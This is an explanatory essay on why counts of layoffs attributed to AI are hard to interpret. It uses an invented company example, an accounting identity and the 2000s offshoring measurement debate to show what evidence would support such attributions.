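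The research firm Gartner calls this kind of cut "repositioning". It estimated that repositioning accounted for 17 percent of layoffs in the first half of 2025 and 7 percent in the second, mostly at technology companies, CFO Brew reported. Challenger recorded 75 AI-attributed cuts in the first half, about 0.01 percent of its total. The two firms' figures were close in the second half, when Gartner linked 13 percent of layoffs to AI in some way and Challenger attributed 12 percent of announced cuts to it. Companies may have been moving money to AI in early 2025 without naming AI as the reason for cuts. But Gartner may also have inferred a purpose that the companies never stated, and it may have studied a different set of layoffs.

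The strongest claim is that the job would still exist if not for AI, which makes AI a but-for cause. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without AI, so even an honest manager is guessing. The guess may be good if the company had approved next year's staffing before it bought the AI system, but it is probably poor if sales were falling at the same time.

Whether AI was a but-for cause of a job cut is a separate question from whether it replaced the workers. AI may take over the work of an office that the company was about to close anyway, replacing workers who would have lost their jobs without it. If a company dismisses its translators because it wrongly expects AI to do their work, they would have kept their jobs but for AI, even though no AI is doing that work.

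A job loss can also have several but-for causes. Suppose a company would have kept a job if sales had held up, and would have kept it if no AI tool could have done the remaining work. Weak sales and AI are then both but-for causes. A table of but-for causes would count this job twice, so its total would exceed the number of jobs lost. Challenger gives each lost job one reason, so its table couldn't be a table of but-for causes even if every employer were honest and correct.

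### An invented example

Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs. It cuts 200 because software already does the work, 300 to pay for the computing power it needs for AI, and 500 because it hired too many people during a boom.

| Meaning of "because of AI" | Jobs | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A system now does the work | 200 | Software has taken over these tasks |
| AI spending took the money | 300 | The savings pay for computing |
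| The company expected AI to make the job unnecessary | 0 | It cut no jobs on the basis of a forecast |
| The job would have survived but for AI | 500 | The company would otherwise have kept the 200 and the 300 |

Challenger may record all 1,000 cuts under AI if the company names AI in its announcement, but records none there if the company calls the cuts a restructuring. A count of 1,000 is wrong under all four meanings. A count of zero happens to be correct for expectation, but it omits the 500 jobs that would not have been cut but for AI.

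Small changes in the facts can change the answers. If falling profits would have forced the company to cut 120 of the 200 replaced workers anyway, the but-for total drops to 380, while the replacement total stays at 200. If the software won't work until next spring, the company has replaced nobody on the day of the announcement and has cut 200 jobs because it expects the software to do the work later. If the software then fails, it never replaces those 200 workers, although AI may still be the reason they lost their jobs.

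A legal duty to disclose AI's role might not produce the right number either. The proposed AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require employers to say when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, according to Allwork.Space. A description published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) uses a lower threshold, that AI was "a factor". The invented company would probably have to answer yes under either wording, and anyone adding up the jobs in such layoffs would then count all 1,000.

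### From the published count to jobs lost

The number of jobs lost to AI differs from the number of AI-attributed cuts in three ways, which a short accounting identity sets out:

jobs lost to AI = *A* − *N* + *F* + *U*

- *A* is the number of AI-attributed cuts.
- *N* is the number of those cuts that AI did not cause or that employers never carried out.
- *F* is the number of cuts that AI caused but Challenger filed under other reasons.
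- *U* is the number of losses that AI caused but no one announced, such as vacancies that employers left unfilled.

The identity holds only if "caused" has the same meaning throughout. For the invented example, it will mean but-for cause. If Challenger files the cuts under AI, *A* is 1,000 and *N* is 500, so the company has lost 500 jobs to AI. If Challenger files them under restructuring, *A* and *N* are zero and *F* is 500, so the loss is still 500. If the company also leaves 50 vacancies unfilled because of AI, *U* is 50 and the loss is 550.

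The published count is too high when *N* is larger than *F* and *U* combined, and too low when it is smaller. Without some knowledge of these terms, the count cannot be treated as an upper or a lower bound. For example, the same published count of 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026 could fit very different totals. If *N* were 100,000, *F* 20,000 and *U* 10,000, AI would have eliminated 72,393 jobs. If *N* were 40,000, *F* 60,000 and *U* 150,000, it would have eliminated 312,393. These values of *N*, *F* and *U* are invented too.

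If every AI-attributed cut were real and caused by AI, *N* would be zero and the count would be a lower bound. If AI never caused a loss that employers explained differently or didn't disclose, the count would be an upper bound. Neither assumption is believable. Challenger's total does limit *F*, the AI-caused cuts that employers explained differently, because employers announced only 550,117 cuts for reasons other than AI in those eleven months. It doesn't limit *U*, the AI-caused losses that employers didn't disclose.

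*U* is also hard to define. Some companies have paused hiring because they expect AI to make their staff more productive, and Gartner's Nate Suda told CFO Brew that these pauses are tentative. The companies keep the positions in their budgets and reconsider every month. Such a vacancy could be a lost job or a delayed hire, and the company may not know which. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would at least require companies to report how many roles they leave unfilled because of AI, according to CIO Dive.

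All the terms in the identity must also cover the same country and period, so a job that a company plans to cut in 2029 does not count as a loss in 2026. The result is a gross figure, so if a company dismisses 300 people to pay for AI and hires 100 AI engineers, that still counts as 300 jobs lost.

### The offshoring precedent

Americans had a similar argument in the early 2000s about offshoring, which means moving work from the United States to other countries. The research firm Forrester predicted that 3.3 million service jobs would move abroad by 2015, and members of Congress wanted to know how many already had. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a better source than press statements, because state officials in its Mass Layoff Statistics program telephoned employers after large layoffs and asked why they had made them.

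Brown and Siegel (2005) described the procedure in *Mass layoff data indicate outsourcing and offshoring work*. When at least 50 people from a workplace with 50 or more employees filed new unemployment claims within five weeks, a state analyst called the employer. If the layoff would last more than 30 days, the analyst asked how many people had lost their jobs and what the economic reason was, then picked the closest category from a list the employer had not seen. Employers could refuse to answer, but 95 percent took part in 2004.

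Until 2004 one of the categories was "overseas relocation". Employers gave that reason for 13,000 of the 1.5 million layoffs in the 2003 data, or 0.9 percent, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *International Trade* (2004). (Brown and Siegel give a total of 1.2 million for that year, which would make the share 1.1 percent.) Bureau officials told the office that offshoring might also have contributed to some layoffs that employers attributed to financial difficulty, a change of ownership or reorganization.

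In January 2004 the bureau stopped accepting relocation as a reason. Brown and Siegel explained that companies move work for a further reason, such as saving money, and that the employers who had volunteered relocation as a reason were not representative. Analysts began asking every employer with a non-seasonal layoff whether it had moved work to another of its own locations or to a different company. Employers who said yes gave the destination and the number of jobs.

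For 2004, employers reported moving work in 366 layoffs, in which 73,217 people lost their jobs. They knew the number of jobs lost for only 382 of the 480 moves, a total of 55,122, so the bureau published a range from 55,122 to 73,217. Moves out of the country accounted for 16,197 jobs, about 2.5 percent of those lost in non-seasonal layoffs. The recorded economic reason for 200 of the 366 layoffs was reorganization, so a table of reasons alone would not have shown that those layoffs involved moving work.

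Critics thought the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures were far too low. Bronfenbrenner and Luce (2004), in *Offshoring*, searched news reports and company information and found 48,417 jobs moving abroad in the first three months of 2004, while the bureau had counted 4,633. They estimated that as many as 406,000 jobs would leave over the whole year, 25 times the bureau's eventual figure. For that estimate, they assumed that news reports cover about two-thirds of moves to Mexico and one-third of moves elsewhere, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Commission Releases Study on the Impact of U.S. Production Shifts to China* (2004). The commission, which had ordered the study, wanted Congress to make companies report such moves.

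Part of the gap arose because the program left out small workplaces, layoffs of fewer than 50 people and work that moved without a layoff. The two counts also measured different events. If a factory announced in February that it would move to Mexico in the autumn, Bronfenbrenner and Luce could count its jobs at once, but the bureau had to wait until the workers filed claims. *Data Dearth in Offshore Outsourcing* (2004), from the Office of Senator Joseph I. Lieberman, cited a more cautious figure from the same research, a confirmed minimum of 25,000 jobs for the quarter, which is still more than five times the bureau's number.

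GAO called the program's data an "imperfect indicator" of job losses from offshoring. The program covered fewer than 5 percent of workplaces, though these employed 57 percent of workers, and 7.2 percent of employers with mass layoffs refused to take part in early 2004. A year later, GAO's *Offshoring of Services* (2005) noted that some definitions of offshoring include jobs that companies create abroad instead of at home. No survey of layoffs can count those jobs. Levine's report for Congress, *Unemployment Through Layoffs and Offshore Outsourcing* (2010), concluded that no database came close to a complete count and that the program probably understated the losses, especially among white-collar workers in service industries.

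When the bureau interviewed some employers again, it also found that they understood the questions, but the person who usually answered was not always the best one to ask. More senior managers were more likely to know why the company had moved the work. The same problem could easily arise with AI, since a human resources manager may know who lost a job but not whether the savings went to data centers.

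The program ended for lack of money, not because of these criticisms. It began in 1984, lost its funding in 1992 and restarted in 1995, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Handbook of Methods* (1997). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2003) announced that it had stopped the program again when funding ran out at the end of 2002, but it evidently found more money, since it published figures for 2003. In 2007 the bureau revised the list of reasons and began to record which business functions each layoff affected. In March 2013, across-the-board federal spending cuts forced the bureau to save more than $30 million by the end of September. It eliminated the program to protect its core work, according to its *BLS 2013 Sequestration Information* (2013).

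The program would be useful now because its list of reasons already included automation. The bureau withheld the 2004 figure for automation under its disclosure rules, probably because so few employers had given that reason.

Offshoring and AI are hard to measure for many of the same reasons. Companies can describe either as a reorganization, either can keep a company from creating new jobs, and people disagree about what each term covers. For both, counts based on public announcements differed greatly from the government's data.

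The parallel is weakest on employers' motives. The employers in the program were answering a state official, and the bureau withheld figures that might identify them, so blaming offshoring could not impress investors. In public, they had good reason to hide offshoring. Bronfenbrenner and Luce quoted a leaked memo in which IBM told managers, "Do not be transparent regarding the purpose/intent", and banned the words "on-shore" and "off-shore". Employers today have reasons both to hide AI's role and to exaggerate it.

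For the offshoring figures, the equivalent of *N* was probably small, because the layoffs had already happened and few employers would have falsely told an official that they were sending work abroad. The bureau's number was therefore close to a true lower bound, and the argument was mostly about how much higher the real number was. Challenger's AI count can't be treated as a lower bound in the same way, because it includes planned as well as completed layoffs and employers can gain from naming AI.

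Offshoring is also easier to identify than job cuts caused by AI. Work that moves to Mexico is still done there, and an employer can say whether it moved. An employer could also say whether software now does the work, but that would miss jobs it cut to pay for AI or in the hope that AI would improve.

### Evidence that would strengthen an attribution

Records of individual tasks are the best evidence that AI has replaced workers. Suppose a support team answered 50,000 customer questions a month before a layoff. If customers still ask 50,000 and software resolves 40,000 of them without human help, the company has a strong case that AI replaced workers. But if customers now ask only 10,000 because many have left, the smaller team may be answering every question itself, in which case AI does not explain the layoff.

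Such records should include the time people spend checking the software. Hoque, Davenport and Scade argue in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* that early AI layoffs often created new demands for human oversight, and they advise companies to break roles into tasks before deciding whom they need. Companies that follow this advice will have the necessary records but may not publish them. The PREPARE Act would have the Labor Department develop benchmarks for which tasks AI may automate. These would show whether a company's claim is plausible, but not whether it has deployed a suitable system.

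Deployment dates help show whether AI had already replaced the workers or the company only expected it to. If the software took over the work in March and the employees left in June, it may have replaced them. If the software wasn't due until the following year, the company acted on a forecast. The order of events doesn't prove the cause, because a company can install software shortly before a layoff it would have made anyway. Usage logs are better evidence than a launch announcement, since companies buy a lot of software that few people use.

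Neither kind of record shows whether the jobs would have survived without AI. For that, the best available evidence is a comparison with similar companies:

effect of AI = change in jobs at the company − change in jobs at similar companies without AI

Suppose the company in the invented example had 10,000 employees, so its 1,000 job cuts were 10 percent of its workforce. If similar companies that had over-hired as much but did not adopt AI cut 5 percent, the difference is 5 percentage points, or 500 jobs, which matches the but-for answer in the table.

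Without such a comparison, a smaller workforce is almost no evidence of AI's effect, because most large companies have been shrinking. S&P Global found that 83 percent of the companies in its index of 1,200 large firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and 13 percent had more. It concluded that AI alone could not explain the recent reductions.

The comparison can go wrong in two main ways. Companies that adopt AI early may differ from the rest, for instance by having over-hired more, and the comparison would then count cuts with another cause as AI cuts. AI can also affect companies that don't use it. If an adopter cuts its prices and takes their customers, they will lay people off too, and the comparison will understate the number of jobs lost to AI.

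Financial returns are poor evidence of whether AI caused job cuts. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reported on a Gartner study in which 80 percent of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce, with no correlation between the reductions and higher returns. That is a reason to doubt that layoffs are a sign of successful AI, but AI may still have replaced workers, because a company can hand work to software and then spend the savings on running it.

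Later rehiring tests whether a company could do without the workers it cut. If it fills the same roles again within a year or two, AI probably wasn't ready to do the work, although the company may have sincerely believed it was. The check has to include contractors and foreign offices, where the same work could reappear without showing up in the company's American headcount. Hiring for different roles casts less doubt on the company's explanation. If it dismissed sales staff to pay for AI, one would expect it to hire engineers.

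A lack of rehiring is weaker evidence, because a company might not rehire either because its software works or because it never needed the workers. In the invented example, the company would not rehire the 500 people it had over-hired.
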